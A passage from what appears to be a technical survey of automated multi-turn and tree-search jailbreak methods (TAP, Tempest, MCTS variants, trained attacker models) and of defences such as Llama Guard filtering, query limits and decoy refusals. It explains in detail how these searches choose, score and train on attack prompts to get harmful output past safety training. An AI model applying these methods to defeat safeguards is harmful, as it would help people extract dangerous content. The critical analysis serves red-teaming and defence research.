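which is below Tempest's 48.2. The same calculation gives at most about 30 queries on each of the other targets, where Tempest averaged 44.0 and 51.8.

Zhou and Arel also varied the number of branches. Tempest succeeded on 41% of goals against GPT-4 with one branch and on 97% with five. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of branching from the effect of sending more prompts, since a single five-turn branch sends only about five. If five separate conversations each had a 41% chance of success, at least one would succeed 93% of the time. The real rate for separate conversations would be lower because goals vary in difficulty, so branching may still have helped.

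The paper also compares Tempest's 97% with 36% for TAP on GPT-4 Turbo. The TAP result comes from HarmBench and uses different goals, so the gap doesn't measure how much multi-turn conversations add.

### The replication on larger models

In December 2025, *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) ran the method on ten newer models, the largest with a trillion parameters. It used the same 100 goals and five-turn limit, generated six new prompts per conversation, and kept up to twelve conversations. The 1,000 searches cost about $2,400 in total.

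| Target | Success | Target queries per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 7.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 24.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 12.7 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 33.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 80.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73% | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 28.0 |

The query counts show that some of these successes took little searching. The first round alone can send six prompts, so most searches against Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 must have ended there, before the program had branched from any response. These two results show that the opening prompts were effective, but they are almost no evidence about trees or long conversations. GLM-4.6, Cogito 2.1 and the gpt-oss models required much more searching, but the study has no linear baseline, so even these results can't show whether a tree was better than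 repeated conversations.

Young also reports an average number of turns for each model, with values up to 22.7, which is impossible for a conversation limited to five turns. This average matches the number of turns stored per goal, which can come from several branches, so it doesn't measure how long a conversation lasted before it succeeded.

DeepSeek V3.1 was the attacker, the main judge and one of the targets. Llama Guard 3 also classified a sample of 500 conversations, and its labels matched DeepSeek's on 78.8%. DeepSeek classified 74 conversations as harmful that Llama Guard classified as safe, and 32 as safe that Llama Guard classified as harmful. A judge that labels too many responses harmful inflates the success rate, so the results may well be too high, although Young calls DeepSeek's tendency conservative and argues that it strengthens the findings.

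The most striking difference is between Kimi K2, at 97%, and Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, at 42%. Young attributes the gap to the reasoning mode, which is plausible because a model that reasons first has more opportunity to notice what a conversation is leading to. However, Moonshot AI released the two as separate models, and further training could also account for some of the difference. The paper cites earlier studies with conflicting results on whether reasoning makes models safer, and some attacks exploit the visible reasoning itself.

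The searches against Kimi K2 Thinking also ended surprisingly early. The settings allow up to 6 + 36 + 72 + 72 + 72 = 258 target queries per search, but the 58 failures can't have averaged more than 48. If the program discarded conversations that scored too low, consistent refusals would have ended a search before it used all its queries. The 42% success rate might have been higher if the program had started another tree after each early failure. Searches against Kimi K2 Thinking still used more than twice as many queries as those against Kimi K2 and succeeded much less often, so it was the harder model to jailbreak.

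### Training an attacker on a tree

Tree search can also generate training conversations for an attacker, as in DialTree, the reinforcement learning system whose filters and branching Guo and colleagues tested. Once trained, the attacker holds a single conversation of up to five turns.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 397 attack conversations to reduce its refusals and teach it to write a plan and a prompt at each turn. They then trained it on 500 goals against Llama-3.2-1B, a very small target. The model wrote four possible next turns for each conversation. The program removed branches that failed its format or topic filters and, if more than 32 remained at a turn, kept 32 at random.

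A completed conversation earned a reward of 1 if a safety classifier found a harmful response anywhere in it, and 0 otherwise. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each conversation's reward with those of the others for the same goal:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Here R_i is the reward for conversation i and G is the number of conversations in the group. Training makes the attacker more likely to produce turns from conversations with a positive advantage A_i, and less likely to produce turns from conversations with a negative one.

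Most early conversations failed, and penalising them also penalised the formatting markers that separate the plan from the prompt. The attacker gradually stopped producing the markers, and within 40 training steps nearly every conversation contained malformed output. Guo and colleagues solved this by exempting the markers from penalties in failed conversations.

### Why siblings make a cleaner comparison

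When two separate conversations end differently, any turn could be responsible. Siblings in a tree share the same goal and history, so any difference in their outcomes must come from the new prompts or what followed them.

Suppose that opening A has continuations A1 and A2, opening B has B1 and B2, and only A1 succeeds. The mean reward is 0.25. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the conversation with A1 has an advantage of +0.75 and the others have −0.25. Opening A appears in one successful and one failed conversation, so its average advantage is +0.25, while B's is −0.25. Training therefore favors A over B as an opening and A1 over A2 as a continuation. If the four conversations each had a different opening, a good opening followed by a poor second prompt would get −0.25.

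The comparison isn't perfect. The target's responses are partly random, so A1 might have succeeded by luck. DialTree also gives every turn in a conversation the same reward, so a useless turn in a successful conversation is still rewarded unless its siblings show that it made no difference.

Such turns seem to be common. He and colleagues took successful attacks, removed one earlier exchange at a time and had the target answer the last prompt again. In 52.9% of cases the new response was still harmful, so they classified the exchange as redundant. They then used this test to divide the reward among turns without building a tree. Their attacker succeeded on an average of 29% of goals before training, 72% after ordinary GRPO and 85% with rewards adjusted for each turn, across three targets and three sets of goals.

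The test requires an extra target response for every exchange it checks, while a tree gets similar information from branches that also explore new prompts. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) takes a simpler approach and rewards each turn according to how far the response meets the goal. This needs no extra responses or branching, but a harmless turn that prepares a later success receives very little reward. *MJ* (2026) emphasises this difficulty, because some turns become useful only several turns later.

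### Separating the tree from the turns and the training

Guo and colleagues extended their comparison of tree-shaped and linear practice from three targets to ten, using the same 200 training goals and a branching factor of 2. The rates for the attacker with only the initial fine-tuning come from a separate experiment on the same targets.

| Attacker | Average success |
|---|---|
| Initial fine-tuning only | 43.9% |
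| Reinforcement learning on linear conversations | 68.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on trees | 77.3% |

Reinforcement learning without a tree accounts for about three quarters of the total gain, and the tree adds 8.5 points. The tree may also have reduced the number of target queries needed during training. With two branches per turn and no pruning or early successes, a tree produces 32 five-turn conversations with 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 target queries, compared with 160 for 32 separate conversations.

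However, training results vary considerably from run to run. When Guo and colleagues repeated DialTree's training with five random seeds, the standard deviation was 6 points on GPT-4o, 8 on o3-mini and 11 on Grok-4. Averaging over ten targets doesn't remove this uncertainty, because one lucky training run can raise the results on all of them. The 8.5-point gain is therefore suggestive, but confirming it would take several runs of each method.

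The evidence for extra turns is harder to interpret. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success with five turns and 35% with one, but five turns also mean more queries. In DialTree's tests, the share of conversations with a fully harmful response rose from 26% at the first turn to 60% at the fourth, partly because the attacker often begins with a harmless question. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single adversarial prompts for the same goals, with one attempt each. This supports the use of conversational context, although the two kinds of attack also came from different methods.

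*M2S* (2025) converts multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts and reports that this helps combine the effectiveness of multi-turn attacks with the efficiency of single prompts. Some of the benefit of multi-turn attacks may therefore come from the conversation's content rather than from the target answering turn by turn. But the method starts from a multi-turn jailbreak that has already been found, so it doesn't show that a single-prompt search would have found the same content.

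An attack can also restart instead of searching a tree. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 goals, first with up to 50 target interactions and then with at most 10. None of the five searched a conversation tree like Tempest's. X-Teaming, which can restart with a new strategy, lost between 16 and 31 points under the lower limit, while Crescendo hardly changed. When three judges also had to agree on each success, Crescendo led on three of the four targets and X-Teaming led on GPT-5.

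In another test, repeated Crescendo conversations eventually did about as well as X-Teaming's planned set of strategies and reached high success rates sooner. A conversation tree should therefore have to beat repeated linear conversations with the same budget. *MT-JailBench* also gives a reason to distrust results from a single judge, since one attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 87% under its own judge to 18% when all three judges had to agree.

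*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) separates branching from selection most clearly, although it studies alignment audits rather than jailbreaks. An audit looks for behavior such as flattery or blackmail by simulating a situation in which it might appear. The linear baseline was Petri, in which one model conducts the conversation and can go back when a line of questioning fails. The beam search kept four conversations and tried two continuations of each for twelve turns. The comparison covered 18 behaviors and three sizes of Gemma 3, and both methods used the same number of tokens.

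Beam search raised the highest judge score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.24 on the smallest model and 0.15 on each of the others, even when it kept conversations at random. Selecting conversations with a value probe added another 0.06 to 0.10. The probe is a linear function of the target's internal activations, trained to predict scores later in the conversation, so it needs white-box access. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which needed 288 extra calls per audit to rank the conversations.

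In these audits, then, most of the gain came from keeping several conversations open, and less from knowing which were best. Results with TAP's yes-or-no judge were consistent with this. The size of the gain may not carry over to jailbreaks, partly because the measure was the highest score in each audit, which favors a method that samples more varied responses even if its typical response scores no higher.

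Training can also change how useful a tree is at test time. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a trained attacker with a tool for querying the target, which lets it branch over variants of a message or continue a conversation without a fixed search algorithm. In Guo and colleagues' tests on four targets, DialTree's attacker succeeded on 85.1% of goals when given one conversation and 98.6% when given three, so a tree would have had little to add. A tree would have had more room to help on Claude 4 Sonnet, where one conversation succeeded on only 71% of goals, but five separate conversations raised that to 96.5% without a tree.

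## Monte Carlo tree search and trees over attack strategies

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps every branch, whereas TAP and Tempest permanently discard those that fall outside the top few. Before each attempt, MCTS chooses which branch to continue, balancing those with high average past rewards against those it has tried less often. The method comes from game-playing programs, including AlphaGo, which beat a leading professional Go player in 2016.

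### One round of MCTS

Each round has four steps:

1. **Selection.** The program starts at the root and keeps moving to the child with the highest selection score, until it reaches a node where it still has untried options.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a child there, such as a new prompt or the next turn of a conversation.
3. **Simulation.** It plays on from the new child with quickly chosen moves, to estimate how good the position is.
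4. **Backpropagation.** It adds the result to the record of every node on the path back to the root. A success deep in the tree therefore raises the average of the opening that led to it.

In TAP, a good rewrite does nothing for the standing of its parent or its siblings.

The usual selection score is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees":

$$\mathrm{UCT}(v)=\frac{Q(v)}{N(v)}+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}.$$

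Here v is the child being considered and u is its parent. N(v) and N(u) count the attempts that have passed through each, and Q(v) is the total reward from the attempts through v. The first term is therefore the average reward. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the program tries v more often and slowly grows while it tries other branches. The tester chooses the constant λ, which sets the size of the bonus.

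Suppose again that the goal is to get the ending of a novel that the target has been told to keep secret. The reward is the judge's score divided by ten, and the program has made ten attempts from three openings. With λ = 0.5, the invented records give these scores:

| Opening | Attempts | Total reward | Average | Bonus | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Y | 3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
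| Z | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The program selects Z, although the target flatly refused Z's only attempt. With a width of 2, TAP would have deleted Z after the first round if X and Y had scored higher. If the new rewrite of Z scores 8, Z's average rises to 0.45 and its UCT score to 1.00, so the program selects Z again. If the target instead refuses again, Z's UCT score falls to 0.65 and the program returns to X.

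The result depends heavily on λ. At λ = 0.3, the program would stay with X, and if X kept averaging 0.5, the program would return to Z only after another 12 attempts. TAP's whole search often takes fewer than 30 queries, so with a small λ the program may run out of queries before it returns to a branch like Z. With a large λ, it spends many of its queries on branches that really are dead ends.

### Simulating a conversation

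A Go program can simulate thousands of games on its own machine. A jailbreak search can't run simulations as easily, because it has to query the target at every simulated turn to find out how the target would respond.

*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used MCTS to search over conversations. Each node is a conversation, and each action is a type of conversational move, which the attacker turns into a prompt. After every exchange, the program also sends the target the original goal, with the conversation so far as context, and judges the response. It leaves this test out of the conversation, so a refusal doesn't affect later exchanges.

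Each turn therefore takes two target queries, so a five-turn simulation takes ten. The published pseudocode adds only the first new turn of each simulation to the tree, so ten queries may produce a single node, whereas TAP gets a scored node from every query.

MUSE succeeded on an average of 37.8% of HarmBench goals across five target models. ActorAttack, the better of two other multi-turn attacks, averaged 20.9%. But there are two reasons to doubt that UCT contributed much to this lead.

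The reward is 1 if the conversation ends in a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. Until the first success on a goal, every branch has an average reward of 0, so UCT picks the branch with the fewest attempts. This spreads attempts evenly instead of directing them toward promising branches. The averages become informative only after a success, so they help a tester find more jailbreaks for the same goal but not the first one.

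The successes also came early. Yan and colleagues report an average of 5.2 model calls per successful attack on Llama-3-70B, 6.0 on Qwen2.5-7B and 7.5 on GPT-4o. Even if these numbers count only target queries, they are below the ten that the first simulation can use. During that simulation the tree has no records yet, so the program chooses its moves at random. A typical success on these three models therefore probably did not need the tree, although some searches must have run longer than the average. The averages for Llama-3-8B (12.1) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26.1) extend past the first simulation.

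The ablation removes one type of conversational move at a time. Against Llama-3-8B, removing any one type lowered the success rate from 35.8% to about 30%. Yan and colleagues didn't replace UCT with random selection, which would have tested the search rule. They also didn't compare MUSE with TAP, and they included PAIR only to see whether MUSE could improve it. Placing MUSE's conversations before PAIR's prompts raised the average success rate on HarmBench from 14.2% to 36.4%, but the comparison doesn't hold the number of queries equal.

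### Searching without full simulations

Other designs avoid most of the computation by leaving out the simulation or replacing it with an estimate. *GPTFUZZER* (2023), an early example, uses a version of UCT to choose which existing prompt to vary next and bases the reward on a test of the new prompt itself.

It also changes the standard method in two ways. Selection can stop partway down the tree, so the program sometimes makes new variations of an older prompt. The program also subtracts a penalty from each reward, which increases with the length of the path, but the reward can't fall below a set minimum. Without the penalty, the program could use most of its attempts on one successful family of prompts and keep extending that branch.

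Moss (2024), in *Kov*, used a second model to estimate what the simulation would have found. Kov searches for short strings of tokens to attach to a request, as GCG does. It has two levels:

- An inner tree search works on Vicuna-7B, an open model whose gradients indicate which token changes are promising. It looks several changes ahead, where GCG takes the best change at each step.
- An outer tree search sends the resulting strings to GPT-3.5 and scores the responses. To judge where a string might lead, it uses an estimate from Vicuna in place of further queries to GPT-3.5.

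The search used only ten queries to GPT-3.5. Kov then got harmful responses for all five test goals, compared with four for GCG and three for the requests alone. All the methods failed on GPT-4. With five goals, a lead of one over GCG is no evidence that Kov is better, and the test included neither TAP nor PAIR.

The reward is also a poor measure of whether a jailbreak succeeded. It averages OpenAI's moderation scores over eleven categories of harm, to keep the search from jumping between categories. A response with the highest possible score in one category and zero in the rest gets a reward of only 0.09. The moderation scores also measure how harmful a text is, not whether it answers the request.

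Moss tested the inner search rule on Vicuna, where the optimiser reached a lower loss with tree search than without it. The loss combines how unlikely the desired opening of the response is with how unnatural the string looks. This result suggests that looking ahead helps when optimising strings on an open model, but it doesn't show that the tree produced more jailbreaks on GPT-3.5.

*Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model* (2025) also simulates attacks without querying the target, by having a language model predict how they would develop. The search then depends on how accurately that model predicts the target's refusals.

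### Choosing among kinds of rewrite

In MACE, a system that trains an attacker and a defender against each other, the tree contains successive rewrites of a single prompt. At each node the program chooses one of eight broad categories of rewriting, and the attacker writes a prompt of that kind. As in TAP, every prompt goes to the target in a new conversation. Li and Song (2027), in *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning*, allow up to eight rewrites in a row and 50 nodes per goal. They score each new node directly instead of simulating further turns. Their selection rule is PUCT, a relative of UCT that adds a prior guess about each action:

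$$U(s,a)=Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k N(s,k)}}{N(s,a)+1}.$$

Here s is the current node and a is a category. Q(s,a) is the average reward, whereas in UCT Q was the total. N(s,a) counts how often the program has taken a from s, the sum counts all attempts from s, and c sets the size of the bonus. The prior P(s,a) is larger when the attacker's confidence in its rewrite is high and when the target seems unlikely to begin its response with a refusal. Computing P(s,a) requires the target's token probabilities, so this is not a black-box method in the sense used for TAP and PAIR.

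The published settings leave little room for exploration. The reward is the average of two scores from 1 to 10, one for harm and one for staying true to the original request, and c is 1. If all eight categories have the same prior, then after 50 attempts from a node, a category tried only once gets a bonus of

$$\frac{1}{8}\times\frac{\sqrt{50}}{2}\approx 0.44.$$

A half-point lead in average reward is enough to outweigh that. Unless the program rescales the rewards, it searches almost greedily once it has tried each category.

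Li and Song gave every attack up to 50 attempts per goal. The table shows each attack's success rate on test goals from the same sources as MACE's training goals, and on a separate set, Malicious-Instruct. MPA is an earlier attack that also uses MCTS.

| Target and goals | PAIR | TAP | *GPTFUZZER* | MPA | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, same sources | 79.2% | 75.6% | 72.6% | 88.6% | 91.4% |
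| Llama-3-8B, same sources | 14.4% | 15.3% | 19.1% | 63.3% | 84.7% |
| Mistral-7B, same sources | 72.7% | 73.5% | 74.8% | 88.5% | 92.3% |
| Vicuna-13B, separate set | 82.3% | 76.8% | 84.6% | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, separate set | 10.2% | 35.2% | 17.6% | 71.3% | 77.8% |
| Mistral-7B, separate set | 80.3% | 71.2% | 75.8% | 87.4% | 89.6% |

MACE leads in every comparison, but its attacker had four rounds of reinforcement learning before the test, while TAP's had none. Attempts also differ in the resources they use, as Li and Song point out. Their search samples several rewrites at a node to reduce the effect of chance. If it samples six per node, the group size they use in training, 50 nodes require 300 target responses.

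MPA is closer to a test of MCTS against TAP, and it averages 82% to TAP's 58%. But MPA also chooses from a set of rewriting actions and uses confidence-based priors, so it differs from TAP in more than the selection rule. *GPTFUZZER*, which uses UCT without those additions, averages 57%, about the same as TAP.

The table is also one of the few comparisons in which TAP has no clear advantage over PAIR. Each leads in three of the six rows, and their averages are within two points. The success measure may have helped PAIR, which has no test to stop off-topic prompts. Half of the measure comes from checking for refusal phrases, and this check counts an irrelevant answer as a success.

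MACE's ablations measure how well a model trained on the search results resists attacks. Replacing MCTS with random rewriting raised the success of attacks on that model by 20.7% (presumably percentage points), while replacing the prior with a uniform one raised it by only 2.9%. Structured search seems to produce much better training data than random rewriting. But random rewriting removes the tree, the feedback and the selection rule together, so the ablation doesn't show whether MCTS is better than TAP's rule of keeping the best w prompts. A run using TAP's rule with the same eight categories would have tested this.

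### Learning which strategies to try

All these searches either start with an empty record for each goal or learn between goals only by training the attacker. TRAP, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh's system, keeps one set of records for a target and updates it from goal to goal. Its tree is a fixed classification of 164 attack strategies, not prompts, with up to four levels from broad families to specific techniques. The researchers built it in advance from published jailbreaks.

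For each attempt, the program walks from the root to one strategy, picks a template for it, and fills in the goal. At node n, each child a has a learned preference H_n(a), and the program mostly chooses a with probability

$$\pi_n(a)=\frac{e^{H_n(a)}}{\sum_b e^{H_n(b)}}.$$

One choice in ten is uniformly random, so no strategy disappears entirely. After the judge scores the response, the program updates the preference for the chosen child by

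$$H_n(a)\leftarrow H_n(a)+0.1\,(R-\bar R)\,(1-\pi_n(a)),$$

where R is the reward and R̄ is a running average. It lowers the preferences for the other children to match. Suppose three children start level and the chosen one earns a reward 2 above average. Its probability rises from 33% to 38%. The decision at the bottom of the tree gets the full reward, and each level above it gets 85% of the reward below. A success thus makes the whole family somewhat more likely, as well as the particular strategy.

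Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh compared TRAP with TAP and PAIR on all 520 AdvBench goals. No method succeeded on gpt-oss-120b. On the other six targets, success rates averaged 79% for TRAP, 17% for TAP and 5% for PAIR. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't equalize the number of queries, but the limits favored the older methods. TRAP had ten queries per goal, while TAP's original settings allow 340.

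TRAP had other advantages. It started with a library of strategies that had worked before and a memory of successful prompts, some of them produced by other attack methods. It also learned from each goal before attempting the next. The two other attacks started with almost nothing, so the test is weak evidence about search rules.

The results are also less certain because the evaluator that graded them had guided TRAP's search and agreed only moderately with human labels. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on real jailbreaks and on failures, was 0.74, compared with 0.92 for GPT-5.2. When the researchers rescored responses from two targets with nine judges, no attack ranked first under all nine.

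TRAP's comparison of a hierarchy with a flat list of the same 36 strategies, described earlier, comes closest to testing the search rule. Over six targets and 52 goals, the hierarchy succeeded in six more of the 312 attacks than the flat list did. Four of the six came from one target, and the flat list did better on another. Repeated runs of TRAP on GPT-4o-mini differed by as much as ten percentage points, so the average gap of two points could easily be chance.

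The comparison may also have favored the flat list. With up to 520 attempts for 36 strategies, the program can try each one about 14 times, so evidence from related strategies adds little. With all 164 strategies, it would have about three attempts for each, and sharing evidence between related strategies should matter more.

Neither version chose strategies at random, so the experiment can't show how much the learning contributed. TRAP averaged 75% on these goals even without its memory of successful prompts. Much of its success therefore likely came from the strategy library.

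A fixed tree is limited to the strategies its designers thought of. *TreeTeaming* (2026), which attacks models that take images as well as text, grows its tree during the search. It begins with three to six strategies and divides its effort among the promising ones. When no strategy meets its threshold for further work, it generates new ones.

### Starting from different identities

Persona-conditioned prompting keeps TAP's search rule and changes what the attacker starts with. Morasso and colleagues have a language model invent several fictional users. Another model restates the goal from each user's point of view, and a separate TAP search is run for each user with its own selection of strategy descriptions.

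With gpt-oss-120b as the target, they ran TAP and a version with six personas on the 50 goals from the original TAP experiment, averaging over three runs. The last column of the table is a calculated limit for restarting ordinary TAP after each failure. If one search succeeds with probability s and takes Q̄ queries on average, then k searches in a row, stopping at the first success, succeed with probability

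$$1-(1-s)^k \quad\text{at a mean cost of}\quad \bar Q\,\bigl[1+(1-s)+\dots+(1-s)^{k-1}\bigr].$$

The column uses as many restarts as fit within the persona version's mean number of queries. It assumes all goals are equally hard, so real restarts would do worse.

| Attacker | TAP success | TAP queries | Personas, success | Personas, queries | Restarted TAP, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% | 56.2 | 97.3% | 90.3 | 92% |
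| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% | 37.2 | 98.7% | 169.1 | nearly 100% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% | 69.5 | 98.0% | 135.6 | 79% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% | 29.8 | 100% | 88.0 | nearly 100% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% | 53.1 | 99.3% | 99.1 | nearly 100% |

The persona version used more queries than TAP with every attacker, so the comparison is uneven. Its lead with Llama and Granite Tiny as attackers is larger than restarting TAP could explain. With the other three attackers, restarting TAP might have done as well with fewer queries. Gpt-oss-120b also served as the judge and ran the off-topic test, so it graded its own responses.

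In another experiment, Morasso and colleagues made the persona version discard candidates that were too similar to one another. With Llama as the attacker, it then succeeded on 94.6% of goals with 61.8 queries, and with Granite Tiny on 96.1% with 70.0. TAP used nearly as many queries with these two attackers and succeeded far less often. With Granite 3.3 8B, however, the persona version succeeded on 87.3% with 95.6 queries, slightly less often than TAP did with 37.2. The similarity filter might have improved TAP too, but the researchers didn't test this.

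A change to the attacker's instructions complicates all of these comparisons. TAP's instructions include a line with the desired opening of the target's response. Some attackers copied this line into their prompts, so Morasso and colleagues removed it and ran the persona version again. With Granite 3.3 8B as the attacker, success rose from 81.2% to 98.7%, and queries fell from 261.5 to 169.1. If the TAP runs kept the line, some of the persona version's lead comes from removing it. With the line in place, the persona version did worse than TAP with this attacker and used seven times as many queries.

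The ablation adds the personas and the strategy descriptions separately. With Llama as the attacker, giving the strategy descriptions to a single TAP search raised its success rate by 34.7 points, which is most of the 39.6-point gain from the full method, without the extra searches. Personas mainly increased the number of different successful prompts per goal, which matters more for collecting examples than for finding one jailbreak. All four versions select prompts by TAP's rule, so the experiment doesn't test that rule.

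## Tests against defended systems, and use in building defences

Companies often run a chat model behind a separate filter to catch what the model's own safety training misses. Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP and PAIR on this setup, using Llama Guard as the filter. For each query, their program passed the prompt and the target's response to Llama Guard. If Llama Guard classified the pair as safe, the attacker and the judge received the response. Otherwise they received a stock refusal.

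### TAP against targets screened by Llama Guard

The filter made little difference to TAP. Its average success rate over the nine targets fell from 78% to 73%, and its average number of queries rose from 35 to 40. On GPT-3.5, the one target not in the table, TAP's success rate rose from 76% to 84%.

| Target | TAP, no filter | TAP, filter | TAP queries, filter | PAIR, no filter | PAIR, filter | PAIR queries, filter |
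|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 100% | 13.1 | 94% | 72% | 11.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 0% | 60.3 | 0% | 4% | 15.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 84% | 27.2 | 60% | 39% | 14.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% | 80% | 33.9 | 44% | 22% | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 96% | 50.0 | 78% | 76% | 40.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 78% | 28.1 | 86% | 48% | 12.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 90% | 15.0 | 81% | 68% | 11.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 44% | 107.9 | 24% | 48% | 50.8 |

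Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks in Chao and colleagues' test of judges, so as a filter it will delay a search more often than stop it.

A filter also lowers the share of reported successes that are real, because it blocks many of the real jailbreaks but few of the harmless responses that GPT-4 wrongly scores as 10. In the earlier example, a filter with Llama Guard's error rates would reduce that share from 83% to about 72%. The human ratings described earlier are for searches without the filter, so the rates in the table may be less accurate than the unfiltered ones.

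TAP leads PAIR by 45 points on GPT-4 and 58 on GPT-4-Turbo, but PAIR probably had a much lower query limit than before. It failed on 61% of goals against GPT-4. If each failure had used 60 queries, the failures alone would have brought its mean to 36.6 queries per goal, but the mean was 14.0. A limit of 16 queries would fit PAIR's results on all six of the older targets in the table, and it is the only limit that fits the Llama-2 results if every failed search reached the limit.

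PAIR's mean of 15.7 for Llama-2 can't cover only successful searches, because PAIR succeeded on two of the 50 goals and the average of two whole numbers is either a whole number or ends in .5.

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were added to the experiment later. The mean number of queries can't exceed the query limit, so PAIR's limit must have been at least 41 on GPT-4o and 51 on Claude. The results on these two models are the fairest comparison of TAP and PAIR with a filter in place. TAP led by 20 points on GPT-4o but trailed by 4 on Claude.

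PAIR's success rate on Claude rose from 24% to 48% when the Llama Guard filter was added. The filter can only replace a response with a refusal, so it can't make a failed prompt succeed. The 95% interval for the difference is 5 to 41 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps the model, the judge or PAIR's settings changed between the two runs. If so, the drops of four to six points in TAP's success rate on several targets are too small to attribute to Llama Guard.

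### Other filters and defences

Li and Song also compared eleven defences, allowing the same 50 attempts per goal as in their comparison of attacks. The next table shows six of them, with success rates averaged over Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

| Defence | Method | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 71% | 64% | 61% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects improbable text | 13% | 60% | 55% |
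| Self-reminder | Reminds the target of its safety rules | 63% | 56% | 48% |
| SmoothLLM | Makes random changes to the prompt | 14% | 26% | 22% |
| CircuitBreakers | Fine-tuning that alters harmful internal states | 10% | 13% | 14% |
| SafeDecoding | Uses a specially trained safety model | 12% | 11% | 12% |
| MACE | Trains on attacks found by tree search | 10% | 8% | 8% |

The perplexity filter stops most of GCG's gibberish but hardly affects PAIR or TAP. This supports Mehrotra and colleagues' argument that attacks in ordinary language are harder to filter.

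TAP has no clear advantage over PAIR here. Its average was higher under five of the eleven defences, and PAIR's was higher under the other six. The success measure again relies partly on refusal phrases, so some of the remaining successes may be harmless responses.

Filters can screen the prompt, the response or both. Morasso and colleagues took 2,090 prompts that had worked on gpt-oss-120b in their persona-based searches and ran them through two newer classifiers. Llama Guard 3 let 82% through and Granite Guardian 3.3 let 71% through. A prompt filter has to recognise a disguised request. Screening responses should be easier because, as *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) points out, successful PAIR and TAP attacks produce harmful text in plain language.

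In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared screening prompts with screening responses on GPT-4.1-mini. They used X-Teaming and a single-prompt attack called DAGR, not PAIR or TAP, on four sets of goals. Without a filter, the average success rate was 91% for X-Teaming and 87% for DAGR. Screening prompts lowered these rates to 66% and 55%, while screening responses lowered them to 15% and 46%.

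### Refusals, repeated queries and rate limits

A target that refuses everything in the same words gives a tree search no useful scores for choosing branches. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) extended PAIR to 15 rounds against Llama-2-7B and found only two successes after the third round, which it attributed to the lack of any signal in the refusals. The goals still unsolved by then were also the hardest, so their difficulty could also explain the result. A better test would run the same search against two versions of one model, one with varied refusals and one with identical refusals.

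An operator can also look for many related queries from one account. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes such methods for classifiers, whose attackers also probe with long series of similar inputs. In one method, an encoder turns each query into a vector, which the system compares with the vectors of earlier queries from the same account. But harmless users may also send similar queries, such as successive stills from a security camera, and one person may control several accounts.

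Detecting users who repeatedly make similar requests has some promise against TAP, because the off-topic test ensures that nearly all of its queries ask for the same thing. But people with innocent questions also rephrase them after a refusal. Detection would also have to be fast, since TAP needed only 12 queries on average on Vicuna. An experiment on language models would need to measure how many searches such a system stops before they succeed, and how many ordinary users it flags.

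A strict query limit could achieve more. In *Fair ASR*, cutting the cap from 100 queries to ten lowered TAP's average success rate from 72% to 45%. An hourly limit is weaker because it only slows the search. At ten queries an hour, a full TAP search of 340 queries would take 34 hours.

### Misleading the judge

Zhao and colleagues argue that ordinary refusals help an iterative attack by revealing which prompts have failed. Their defence, ProAct, replaces refusals with decoys, which look like harmful answers but contain nothing useful. When the target refuses, a second model receives a short summary of the request and writes a decoy. A third model checks whether the decoy would pass for a jailbreak and, if not, sends it back with comments. The attack's judge then classifies the decoy as a success, and the search stops.

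The earlier formula for false successes shows why this can work. Suppose each query has a 5% chance of producing a real jailbreak. Without decoys, 60 independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time. With decoys that convince the judge on 20% of queries, the chance of a real jailbreak falls to 20%, however long the search can run.

These are the success rates on JailbreakBench:

| Target | PAIR | PAIR with ProAct | TAP | TAP with ProAct |
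|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 0% | 84% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% | 1% | 74% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45% | 1% | 68% | 9% |

On the other three targets (Llama-3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5-mini), neither attack's success rate exceeded 6% even without ProAct, and both fell to zero with it. TAP kept more of its success than PAIR, perhaps because more of its opening prompts worked before the target had refused anything.

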